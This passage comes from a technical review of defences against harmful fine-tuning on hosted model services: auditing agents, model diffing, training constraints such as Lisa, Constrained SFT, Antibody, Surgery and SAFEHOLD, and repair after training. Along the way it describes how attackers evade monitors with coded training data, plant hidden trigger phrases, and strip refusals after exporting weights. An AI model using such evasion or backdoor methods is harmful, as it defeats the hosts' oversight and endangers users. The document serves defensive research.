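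Monitoring is harder if the customer has trained the model to converse in a code, as in some of the attacks that Egler and colleagues tested. A classifier may fail to flag harmful text that it can't decode. The host could treat unreadable traffic as suspicious, but some codes look like ordinary English.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that examines a fine-tuning job before the host deploys the resulting model. Egler and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent could read individual examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, query both models and run code. It could also run the benchmark of 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' study, or adapt it to a suspected attack.

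Reading the training data helps the agent decide what to test. If many examples share an odd instruction, for example, the agent can put that instruction before a harmful request and send both to the original model and the tuned one. If the original model refuses and the tuned model answers in full, the agent has good evidence that the training removed a safeguard. A fixed list of test prompts is unlikely to contain that combination of instruction and request.

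The study ran 20 audits of each of the eight harmful models and five benign ones with each set of tools, more than 1,400 in total. The table gives the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of audits of benign models that raised one, and it depends on how high a risk score must be to count as an alarm.

| What the agent could use | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
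|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark, summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, ten audits plus a lead auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

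The main result, from 260 audits with the fullest set of tools, is a 56.2% detection rate at 1% false positives. The agent detected every attack at least some of the time. It did worst on an attack whose training data contained almost no visible hint of harm. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers can still evade the agent frequently.

The false-positive rates are uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. If the host allowed no false alarms, the most complete set of tools would detect 6.2% of the attacks instead of 56.2%. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and these audits covered only five models.

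On the other hand, the benign models were a difficult set. One had been trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and another on insecure code written for teaching. Some of the alarms were arguably correct. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, although the answers were not much use. A host that wants to catch accidental safety erosion would want to know about such a model, but the scoring counts flagging it as an error.

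In the last row of the table, ten agents audit each job separately, and a lead auditor reads their reports and investigates further. This raised the detection rate without false positives from 5.6% to 49.4% with the same tools. A single agent can fixate on a few examples, but the lead auditor can compare its findings with those of the others. Using several agents costs more, but a single audit with these tools cost only about $1, while the fine-tuning job itself cost $120 on average.

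An attacker who knows about the agent could try to make the dataset unreadable or misleading. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, though they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The result also depends on the auditing model. OpenAI's o3 and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B were worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at bringing out the harmful behaviour, and newer models may well be better at it.

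### Comparing the tuned model with its base

Egler and colleagues' agent could only question the models, but a host also has the weights, so it can compare the tuned model's internals with the base model's. This technique is called model diffing. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities the two models give to possible next tokens, even on text unrelated to the hidden behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares models that have secret triggers with their base models, using weights, activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) and output probabilities.

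Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, turns the difference in activations into a single score. The method runs 10 to 30 prompts through both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, then helps to remove differences that only reflect writing style. For a prompt x, the score is

S(x) = ‖filtered change in activations on x‖²

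The host averages this over the prompts and compares the result with the scores of benign tuned models. In a model with half a billion parameters, the score almost perfectly separated versions trained on data with 1% harmful medical advice from clean ones. Outputs showed no clear sign of harm until harmful advice made up 7.5% of the data.

This method would greatly improve on output tests if it carried over to hosted services. But the largest of Parekh's four models had only about two billion parameters, and the method did noticeably worse on one of them. The benign comparisons were also narrow. Hosts train models on legal forms, game dialogue, protein data and much else, and each of these may shift the activations differently.

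### False alarms among honest customers

A detector can be much better than today's auditing agents and still reject more honest jobs than malicious ones. Suppose a host receives 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 80% of malicious jobs with a false-positive rate of 1%:

malicious jobs caught = 0.80 × 100 = 80

honest jobs blocked = 0.01 × 9,900 = 99

More than half of the 179 blocked jobs are legitimate. With the 56.2% detection rate from the auditing study, the host would catch 56 malicious jobs and still block 99 legitimate ones. If only ten of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, even with the better detector the host would block about 100 legitimate jobs to catch eight malicious ones.

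An alarm is therefore a poor basis for an automatic ban, but it can justify human review of the job. A large provider could probably handle 179 reviews for every 10,000 jobs. It would also have to limit repeated attempts. If each malicious upload had an independent 20% chance of getting through, an attacker with three tries would have about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

Customers have described blocked jobs on public forums. Nobody has independently checked these reports, and they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because people whose jobs run smoothly have little reason to post. Some of the customers may also have been wrong about their own data.

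The customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* had checked every line with OpenAI's public moderation tool. It flagged hardly anything, but OpenAI rejected the file. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer reported that OpenAI had accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, although the moderation tool had flagged none of it. A third customer, in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, ran two jobs at once that differed only in the label on the standing instructions. One job finished and the other failed.

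Microsoft's customers have had similar trouble. Cohen (2024) reports in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* that Microsoft's screen rejected a dataset for violence even though he had cleaned it with OpenAI's moderation tool. Some of the data came from films and television. Cohen complained that Microsoft had not said which lines caused the rejection, so he couldn't tell how much of the dataset to change.

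The public moderation tool might not have been a good guide anyway. Egler and colleagues ran it on HelpSteer, a public dataset they used as a benign example, and it flagged 10.75% of the entries, including a harmless passage about death. When they hid a small share of harmful training data among HelpSteer examples, the tool flagged none of the harmful data.

Other complaints concern the test of the finished model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with a dataset and settings that had passed before, but this time the model failed. A respondent in the thread wrote that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job, but did not explain what had gone wrong.

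More specific error messages would help customers fix their data, but they would also help attackers find out what the filter looks for. In a thread about training on images, *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a reply apparently from OpenAI's staff said that the company had kept its messages vague at first to prevent abuse but was now making them more specific. The reply also acknowledged that the moderation system sometimes blocks images incorrectly.

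### The same data can produce different safety scores

Some of this inconsistency may come from the models themselves. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and on Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They also trained Llama on its own answers, which brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They tested these on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and measured the share that each checkpoint fulfilled.

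In the most extreme case, four epochs of training Llama on Dolly gave a score of either 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the seed, a difference of about 40 out of 440 requests. A host with a pass threshold of 0.78 would have accepted one model and rejected the other. A real host would set a far lower threshold, but the seed can still change the result if the scores fall on both sides of it.

Part of the variation comes from the test. At a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choice partly random, the same model got different scores in repeated tests. Scores generally varied more for tuned models than for the originals. One tuned model refused to insult foreign students on one attempt and produced a string of xenophobic remarks on another.

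For a host, the two sources of variation mean different things. If one seed produces a model that really is more harmful than another, the host is right to reject it, however unfair this seems to a customer who changed nothing. Randomness in the test is worse, because it can pass a harmful model or fail a safe one. With n test prompts and a true failure rate f, the standard error of the measured rate is

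√(f(1 − f)/n)

For f = 5%, this is about 7 percentage points with ten prompts and about 1 point with 500. A host with a separate threshold for each category needs many prompts in every category.

Testing more categories also makes a safe model more likely to fail by chance. If it had an independent 1% chance of failing each of 13 categories, it would fail the whole test about 12% of the time, since 1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.12. The host could use a larger set of prompts to retest models that score close to a threshold. It should not let customers retry until they pass, because an attacker could keep resubmitting a harmful model until it passed by chance.

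Researchers testing whether a defence works also have to allow for variation between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the sampling error on a 1,000-question accuracy test was ±3.4 percentage points, while the variation between training runs was about twice as large. Although this was not a safety test, it gives the same reason to distrust a small difference in safety results between two single runs.

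### Why downloading the weights removes the checks

Data screening and monitoring work only when the customer sends data to the host, so neither works once the customer trains and runs the model elsewhere.

A test of the finished model applies only to the weights that were tested. A managed service could require a test before allowing an export, which would catch some accidental losses of safety. But a malicious customer could pass the test with a harmless model and remove its refusals after export.

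Microsoft avoids these problems by not letting customers download the weights of models they tune for its serverless deployment, where Microsoft runs the machines.

An honest weight holder can still use the same methods. For example, a company that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model could compare it with the public base model before putting it into a product.

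## Changing the training procedure to preserve safety

A training-stage defence can limit how much harmful examples change the model, even if the host's checks miss them. In the notation θ' = A(θ₀, D), the customer still chooses the data D, but the host replaces the ordinary training procedure A on every job with one designed to preserve the model's refusals.

The host can mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, block changes to some parts of the model, penalise drift from the original model, or reduce the influence of examples that look harmful. Several recent methods combine these approaches.

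### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest approach is to train on harmful requests paired with refusals alongside the customer's data. The host minimises

L(θ) = L_customer(θ) + μ L_safety(θ)

Both terms are the ordinary supervised loss, the first over the customer's examples and the second over the host's refusals, and μ sets the weight of the second. If a training step weakens a refusal, the second term rises, and later steps push the model back toward refusing.

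The refusals have to make up a reasonable share of the training data. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, adding 1,000 refusals to Alpaca removed only about a third of the harmful responses. One likely reason is that the refusals were 2% of the data, since Alpaca has about 50,000 examples. A host can keep refusals from being diluted by making them a fixed share of every batch, however large the customer's file is.

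Lisa, a 2024 method from Huang and colleagues, alternates between the two kinds of data. It trains on the customer's examples for a while, then on refusals, then on the customer's examples again. A proximal term, which penalises distance from a given point, stops each phase from undoing the other:

customer phase: minimise L_customer(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²

safety phase: minimise L_safety(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_c‖²

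Here θ_s is the model at the end of the last safety phase, θ_c is the model at the end of the last customer phase, and ρ sets how strongly the host keeps the two models close.

Lisa's results vary between models. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, fine-tuned three open-weight models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Lisa cut the share of harmful responses from 27.6% to 14.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 27.3% to 17.2% on Qwen2.5-14B. On Gemma-2-9B the share rose from 27.3% to 32.2%.

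Training on refusals of ordinary harmful requests also does little against a hidden trigger. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) built a training file in which half the examples were refusals and half were harmful answers to requests containing a trigger phrase. After ordinary fine-tuning on this file, five open-weight models fulfilled at most 8% of harmful requests without the trigger, but four of them fulfilled more than 90% with it. Because such a model already rarely fulfills harmful requests without the trigger, a host that mixed in more refusals of those requests would mainly make it look safer.

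### Freezing parameters and projecting updates

If refusals depend mainly on certain layers, the host can freeze those layers and train the rest. Let Δ be the step that ordinary training would take, and let m be a list with a 0 for every frozen weight and a 1 for every other weight. The host applies

θ_new = θ + m ⊙ Δ

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, list a 2025 method called Safety Layers among those that constrain updates in this general way. SaLoRA, which *Antibody* describes, adds a fixed safety module that the customer's training can't change.

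Safety may depend on a combination of many weights instead of a neat set of layers. In that case, the host can protect a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of all weights. It removes the part of each step that lies in the protected subspace and applies the rest:

Δ' = Δ − BBᵀΔ

The columns of B are unit vectors, perpendicular to one another, that span the protected subspace.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Training on the customer's data would produce the update (3, 4), and the host has found that refusals depend on the direction (0, 1). The part of the update along that direction is (0, 4), so the host subtracts it and applies (3, 0). An attacker who has the weights and the same data skips the subtraction and applies (3, 4).

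Projection can also fail on a hosted service, because (0, 1) may not be the only direction that affects safety. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse falls by 1 for each unit moved along the second weight and by 0.5 for each unit along the first. The full update lowers it by 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 5.5, and the projected update lowers it by only 1.5. But if the customer's data keeps producing the same update, four projected steps reach (12, 0) and lower it by 6, which is more than the single unprotected step does.

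The protected subspace can also become outdated during training. A host usually finds it by studying the original model, and after thousands of steps in other directions, refusals may depend on directions outside it. Frozen layers have a similar weakness, because training can still change the inputs they receive from earlier layers and lead later layers to stop using their outputs.

Optimisers such as AdamW rescale each weight's gradient separately. If the host projects the gradient before this rescaling, the resulting step can still move the weights along a protected direction. The host should therefore project the final step.

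Projection can make fine-tuning less effective for honest customers. In the two-weight example, the host discarded the larger part of the update. If the direction (0, 1) also helps with the customer's task, the model will learn that task more slowly or not at all. This seems a realistic worry. Tian and colleagues cite *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, by Ponkshe and colleagues, on the overlap between the parts of a model that handle safety and those behind its general abilities.

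Liu and colleagues tested SPARD, a method that combines "safety projection" with selection of the training data. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, SPARD cut harmful responses on Llama-3-8B from 27.6% to 20.6%. It did not reduce task accuracy, but it gave weaker protection than Lisa in the same experiment. Other methods, such as Safe LoRA, apply the projection once, after training.

### Penalising drift from the aligned model

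Instead of blocking particular directions, the host can let every weight move and penalise changes in what the model says. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model's probabilities π_θ and those of the original aligned model, π_ref:

L(θ) = L_customer(θ) + λ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

with the sum running over every token v that could come next. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. For example, suppose the aligned model starts its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time. If the tuned model does so 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.51, and if it does so only 10% of the time, the divergence is about 1.76.

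A fixed λ is hard to set. Goel and colleagues trained two small models on only harmful examples. With a weight of 0.9 on the task loss and 0.1 on the penalty, both models fulfilled more than 89% of harmful test requests. Reversing the weights reduced this to 9.3% and 6.7%. But a heavy penalty also limits how much honest customers can change the model, which is what they are paying for.

If customers can fine-tune the same model repeatedly, as they can on Foundry, the host should measure drift from the developer's original model, not from the model each job starts with.

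#### Protecting the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues proposed a more selective penalty in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They argued that fine-tuning attacks do most of their damage by changing the first few tokens of a response. Once a model has begun with "Sure, here is", it tends to continue. Their method, often called Constrained SFT (for supervised fine-tuning), therefore restricts the early tokens tightly and the later ones loosely. In the form that Goel and colleagues give, the loss for one example is

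L(θ) = − Σ (2/β_t) log σ(β_t log R_t)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and R_t is the tuned model's probability for target token t divided by the aligned model's. The host chooses a strength β_t for each position.

The effect is easier to see in the gradient. Differentiating the loss shows that each token's ordinary gradient gets multiplied by

2 / (1 + R_t^β_t)

At the start of training, R_t = 1 and the multiplier is 1, so the method begins like ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose the host sets β = 2 for the first five tokens and β = 0.1 for the rest. Once the model is ten times as likely to produce a target token as it was before fine-tuning, the multiplier is 2/101, or about 0.02, for an early token and 0.89 for a later one, so learning has nearly stopped for the early token but continues almost normally for the later one.

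This design suits tasks with long answers better than tasks with short ones, where the whole answer may fall among the protected tokens. Liu and colleagues found that Constrained SFT did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on maths, where a solution runs to many tokens. But it was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning at classifying the sentiment of film reviews (87.8% versus 94.5%) and at classifying news stories (84.1% versus 90.3%).

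A model can also begin with a refusal and then comply. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful examples and examined 32 requests for which the model still had a more than 90% probability of opening with a refusal. In 22 of them, it started to refuse and then produced harmful content. Early tokens clearly matter, but a defence that protects only them can miss such cases.

#### Adapting the penalty to the data

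Goel and colleagues raise the penalty when a batch looks risky and lower it when the batch looks harmless. Their loss at step t is

L_t = (1 − λ_t) L_customer + λ_t KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

λ_t = 0.1 + 0.8 s_t

where s_t is a risk score from 0 to 1. They tried two ways of producing the score. One is a simple linear classifier that reads the original model's activations at the last token of the request, before the model has written anything. The other asks a separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, to grade the responses.

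The tests of adaptive regularisation covered five models with three to eight billion parameters. In the hardest test, each model was trained for 20 epochs on 300 harmful examples and no benign ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 96% to 97%. With adaptive regularisation it was 1.7% to 9.1%, close to the rates before training. It was 4.3% to 14.0% with constrained SFT and 63% to 69% with Lisa.

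The training and test requests both came from HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, so the models had probably been trained on harmful answers to the test requests. This makes the result with a defence more impressive, but it also inflates the rate of harmful responses without one. On average over HEx-PHI and four other benchmarks, 62.9% of responses were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, 8.9% with Constrained SFT and 6.5% with adaptive regularisation.

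When 1% to 9% harmful examples were mixed into Alpaca, attacks succeeded 63% to 95% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 1% to 9% of the time after fine-tuning with adaptive regularisation. The defence slightly lowered answer quality. A judge preferred the models' answers to a reference 53% to 79% of the time with the defence, compared with 59% to 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The adaptive penalty did no better than the fixed heavy one when all the training data was harmful. Goel and colleagues' two small models reached 9.1% and 6.7% with the adaptive penalty, almost the same as with a constant weight of 0.9. This is expected, because every batch is risky and λ_t stays near its maximum. The argument for adapting the penalty is that it leaves the model free to learn from benign batches.

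It also depends on the risk score. If an attacker's examples look harmless to the critic, λ_t falls towards 0.1, and the fixed-weight experiment suggests that such a small penalty gives almost no protection. The coded conversations in some of Egler and colleagues' attacks seem a natural way to cause this. Goel and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that performance worsens in proportion to the critic's average error. That is reassuring if the critic makes only occasional mistakes, but an attacker would try to cause a large error on every example.

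### Weakening the influence of harmful examples

The host can also try to stop the model from learning the harmful examples while it learns the others. *Antibody* does this by giving each example in a batch its own weight. For a request x with target response y, it compares how likely the current model is to give that response with how likely it is to give a generic refusal y_r:

r(x, y) = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_θ(y_r | x) )

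wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The sum runs over the batch, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the weights differ. If the model is much more likely to refuse than to give the target response, the example is probably harmful and gets a small weight.

Suppose a batch has three benign examples with r = 2 and one harmful example with r = −2, and τ = 1. The harmful example gets a weight of about 0.006, and each benign one gets about 0.33. In ordinary training, each would get 0.25. The host doesn't need to label the data, since the model's own refusals identify the harmful examples.

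The weights always add up to 1, which is a weakness when all the examples are harmful. If all four examples are harmful and have r = −2, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the model learns from them just as it would in ordinary training. The weighting therefore needs a mixture of benign and harmful data, which Antibody's threat model assumes.

Antibody also changes the model before the customer's data arrives, so it is partly an alignment-stage defence. The provider trains the model to refuse while reducing a second quantity:

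L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all φ within distance ρ of θ

One term in the training loss measures how much better the model could get at producing harmful answers after a small change to its parameters. When this term is small, harmful examples produce small gradients at the start of fine-tuning. Another term trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful fine-tuning step, so that the weights wᵢ remain reliable for longer.

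In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them GSM8K problems and 20% harmful. A moderation model flagged 23.9% of responses as harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.1% with an alignment-stage method called Booster, 5.9% with Lisa and 1.2% with Antibody. Antibody also raised maths accuracy from 10.9% to 15.1%, although Booster reached 16.3%. As the harmful share of the training data increased from zero to 25%, the rate of harmful responses rose from 2.1% to 27.9% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed between 0.9% and 1.3% with Antibody.

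Much of this reduction comes from the alignment stage. Flattening the harmful loss alone cut the rate from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the example weights cut it to 4.4%, and the extra refusal training before release cut it to 1.2%. A host that applied only the example weights to an ordinary model shouldn't expect a rate as low as 1.2%.

Antibody did much worse on open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval than on the other datasets. It left 24.2% of responses harmful, compared with 39.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 11.4% for Lisa. The researchers trained for 100 epochs on this dataset and 20 on the others, so the cause could be the kind of data or the longer training. They also ran this experiment only once.

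#### Surgery

Liu and colleagues try to suppress harmful learning inside the model's attention heads. An attention head is a component that computes how much each token draws on the other tokens in the text. In many heads, one token, usually the first, receives far more attention than its meaning would justify. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

For each head h, let α_h be the average attention that the other tokens give to the sink. Liu and colleagues measure it on harmful requests with harmful answers and on harmful requests with refusals, and take the difference:

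d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

They found that fine-tuning on more harmful data gave more heads a positive d_h. Their method, Surgery, therefore adds a penalty for positive values:

L(θ) = L_customer(θ) + γ × (average over heads of max(0, d_h))

If a head gives the sink an average attention of 0.62 on harmful answers and 0.55 on refusals, the difference of 0.07 counts toward the penalty. If the figures are reversed, the head adds nothing to the penalty.

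The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the method works. In one series of models, raising the harmful share of the data from zero to 50% increased the number of heads with a positive d_h only from 553 to 580. Liu and colleagues also switched off heads with positive values and concluded that this made the model less harmful, although they state the opposite in one sentence, probably by mistake.

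The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on 1,000 GSM8K and harmful examples. All the defences in it were tested with the same data, model and judge.

| Method | Harmful responses, no harmful data | Harmful responses, 10% harmful data | Harmful responses, 20% harmful data | Maths accuracy, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.1% | 27.6% | 28.0% | 64.7% |
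| Lisa | 11.3% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 69.5% |
| Constrained SFT | 13.5% | 17.6% | 22.3% | 67.6% |
| SPARD | 12.4% | 20.6% | 21.2% | 68.2% |
| Surgery | 5.5% | 8.9% | 9.3% | 68.5% |

Surgery also gave the lowest rate of harmful responses on Gemma-2-9B (8.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (11.3%), with roughly the same maths accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning. But at ten times the usual learning rate, harmful responses rose to 23.3% and maths accuracy fell to 6.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning also broke down, so no sensible customer would choose that rate, but an attacker who wants only harmful answers might. A host that uses Surgery should limit the learning rates it offers.

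In these experiments, the defender's and the attacker's harmful examples came from the same collection, but a real attacker's data may look quite different. The defended model held up on requests from two other benchmarks, with harmful responses at 9.5% and 13.0%, but the attacker's examples still came from the same collection as the defender's.

### When every example is harmful

Tian and colleagues designed SAFEHOLD for a host that may receive a file with no benign examples at all. The method makes no attempt to find harmful data. At every step it trains on the customer's example as submitted and also on eight harmful requests that the host has chosen in advance, all with the same two-sentence refusal:

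L(θ) = L_customer(θ) + 0.6 L_anchor(θ) + 1.0 L_refusal(θ)

The anchor term is the KL divergence between the tuned and the original model at the first token of the response, averaged over the eight requests. The refusal term is the ordinary supervised loss on the whole refusal. SAFEHOLD combines mixing with a drift penalty, and the refusal term protects the later tokens that a penalty on the opening alone would miss.

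Keeping the safety examples separate from the customer's data also helps because a host that chose refusal examples to match the subject of the upload could fail to protect the refusals that the upload damages. In one of Tian and colleagues' experiments, general harmful examples damaged a coding model's refusals to write malware more than harmful examples about code did.

In their main test, Tian and colleagues used 300 harmful examples and five models that can write code, each with three to eight billion parameters. They measured how often the models fulfilled requests for malicious code on three benchmarks.

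| Training | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original models) | 52.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.1% |
| Vaccine (an alignment-stage defence) | 93.9% |
| Lisa | 47.4% |
| SAFEHOLD, anchor term only | 71.9% |
| SAFEHOLD, refusal term only | 43.3% |
| SAFEHOLD, both terms | 23.1% |

The original models were already poor at refusing these requests, so SAFEHOLD made most of them safer than they had been before the attack, though still not safe. Mistral-7B fulfilled between 32% and 45% of the requests, depending on the benchmark.

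SAFEHOLD models solved 48.4% of ordinary programming problems on average, compared with 42.0% for the original models and 38.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. They refused 2.7% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 4.3% for the original models and 59% after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples. The 59% is strange because those models had just learned to comply with nearly everything, and until it is explained, the original models are the better baseline.

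The attack success rate is sensitive to the balance between the terms. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, it was 34.8% at a refusal weight of 1.0, but 69.7% at 0.5 and 59.2% at 2.0. The default setting gave the best average for all five models, on the same benchmarks used for the main results. A host with another model would have to search for its own setting, which might not work as well.

### Why the results don't make a ranking

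Lisa and Constrained SFT are baselines in several of these papers, and their results show how much a defence's score depends on the experimental setup. All the models in the table are Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Defence | Source | Harmful share of data | Harmful responses, ordinary → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | *Antibody* | 20% | 23.9% → 5.9% |
| Lisa | Liu and colleagues | 20% | 28.0% → 14.8% |
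| Lisa | Tian and colleagues (one benchmark) | 100% | 97.0% → 47.5% |
| Lisa | Goel and colleagues | 100% | 96.9% → 69.0% |
| Constrained SFT | Liu and colleagues | 20% | 28.0% → 22.3% |
| Constrained SFT | Goel and colleagues | 100% | 96.9% → 4.3% |

Constrained SFT looks weak in one paper and excellent in another, even though the second paper used a much heavier attack. The papers used different training data, learning rates, test requests and judges. For example, Tian and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response scores at least 3 out of 5 for harm, whereas Qi and colleagues (2023) counted only scores of 5. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

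The figures of 1.2% for Antibody and 23.1% for SAFEHOLD don't show that Antibody is safer, because Antibody's is for a maths dataset with some harmful examples and SAFEHOLD's is for an attack using only harmful examples. Comparisons within one paper are more useful, though a host should repeat them on its own model before relying on them.

An improvement in task accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning may not be an improvement over the original model. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 89.2% to 74.1%, and fine-tuning with adaptive regularisation reduced it to 78.5%. A customer would have been better off not fine-tuning in either case. The defended model probably did better than the ordinarily fine-tuned one because it stayed closer to the original.

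### What the host needs and what it costs

These methods all require control of the training step, but they differ in what the host must have ready before it accepts a job.

| Method | Safety data | Reference model | Extra work for each job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Harmful requests with refusals | None | Training on the added examples |
| Freezing or projection | Enough to find the protected layers or directions | Needed once, to find them | Little for freezing; a projection at every step otherwise |
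| Constrained SFT | None | Its probability for each target token | One pass over the customer's data, or a second model in memory |
| Adaptive regularisation | Labelled requests to train the classifier, or a judge model | Its probabilities for every possible token | Scoring the data and comparing the two models |
| Surgery | Harmful requests with harmful answers and with refusals | None | Measuring attention on both sets at every step |
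| Antibody | Refusals and harmful answers, for the alignment stage | None during fine-tuning | Scoring a generic refusal for every example |
| SAFEHOLD | Eight harmful requests and one refusal | Its first-token probabilities for those eight | Eight short examples at every step |

Antibody also requires someone to prepare the base model. A developer that runs its own service can do that, but a host that sells another company's closed model would need that company's help.

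A reference model can double the memory a job needs. Goel and colleagues avoid this by running the original model over the customer's data once and storing its outputs, which reduces the extra memory to 25% with the classifier or 5% with the judge. The classifier adds almost no training time, and the judge adds 17.5%. But the stored outputs take about 74 GB for 300 examples of 2,048 tokens each, because the method needs a number for each of 32,000 possible tokens at every position. For 10,000 such examples, they would take about 2.5 TB. Constrained SFT needs only one number per position, so it would store about 2.5 MB for the same 300 examples.

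Liu and colleagues timed the defences on the same machines. Ordinary fine-tuning took 0.19 hours, Surgery 0.24, Constrained SFT 0.28, Lisa 0.42 and SafeGrad 1.47. Surgery therefore added 26% to the training time, though Liu and colleagues call this overhead negligible. If the cost rose by the same proportion, Surgery would add about $32 to the average fine-tuning job in Egler and colleagues' study, which cost $120. An audit in that study cost about $1. A host could reasonably audit every job and keep an expensive training-stage defence for customers it knows little about.

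SAFEHOLD's overhead depends on the batch size. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, each step used one customer example of up to 512 tokens, and the eight safety examples together probably totaled about as many tokens. With 16 customer examples in a batch, the same eight safety examples would add relatively little.

### Whether the methods make sense only on a host

These methods constrain an attacker only on a hosted service, because an attacker who holds the weights can set μ, λ or γ to zero. They still measurably help an honest weight holder, such as the hospital that tunes its own model. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with no harmful data, the model fulfilled 12.3% of harmful requests after ordinary training and 2.7% after training with adaptive regularisation. In Liu and colleagues' clean runs, Surgery cut harmful responses from 15.1% to 5.5%.

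The protection isn't always enough. In the same GSM8K experiment, Phi-3.5-mini fulfilled 29% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and still fulfilled 19% with the defence. An honest team therefore needs to test the finished model, whichever method it uses.

A customer of a managed service such as Tinker can adopt some of the methods too. Tinker's custom losses can use the probabilities of the tokens in the training text, which is all that mixing, Constrained SFT and Antibody's example weights require. A full KL penalty also needs the probabilities of every other token in the vocabulary, and Surgery needs the attention inside the model, so a customer couldn't implement either with the training text's token probabilities alone.

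### Customers who need different refusals

Some honest customers want to change what the model refuses. A security company may need it to explain how a piece of malware works, and a poisons helpline may need frank answers about overdoses. The methods in this section treat such changes as damage. Antibody gives the least weight to examples that the original model would refuse, which are the ones these customers want it to learn from. A drift penalty also makes it harder for a school to train the model to refuse more, because it penalizes departures from the original model's behavior, including new refusals.

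Content moderation raises a subtler version of the problem, because a company that wants a model to label abusive posts has to train it on abusive posts. Goel and colleagues' classifier scores each request before the model has answered, so it may rate the whole dataset as dangerous and restrict training, even though every target response is a harmless label. Their judge, which can read the answers, might avoid this mistake.

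The host could make exceptions for vetted customers. For a security company, it might lower the penalty or use a reference model that already answers questions about malware, in either case keeping refusals about weapons and child abuse in the training mix. It would then have to check that the exception stays narrow. SAFEHOLD's eight general requests were enough to strengthen refusals about malicious code, which suggests that refusals spread easily from one subject to another. Compliance may spread the same way, as it did in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments.

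## Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A host can also let ordinary fine-tuning finish and repair the model afterwards. In the notation θ' = A(θ₀, D), this adds one more step:

θ* = R(θ')

Here R is the repair and θ* is the deployed model. R works on the fine-tuned weights, so the host doesn't need to control the learning rate or the number of epochs.

### The repairer has to go last

A repair lasts only until somebody changes the weights again. If a customer fine-tunes θ* on more harmful examples, that training simply starts from the repaired weights. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this limit in its threat model, which assumes that the provider applies its patch after the customer's training, serves the model through an API, and releases neither the weights nor the patch.

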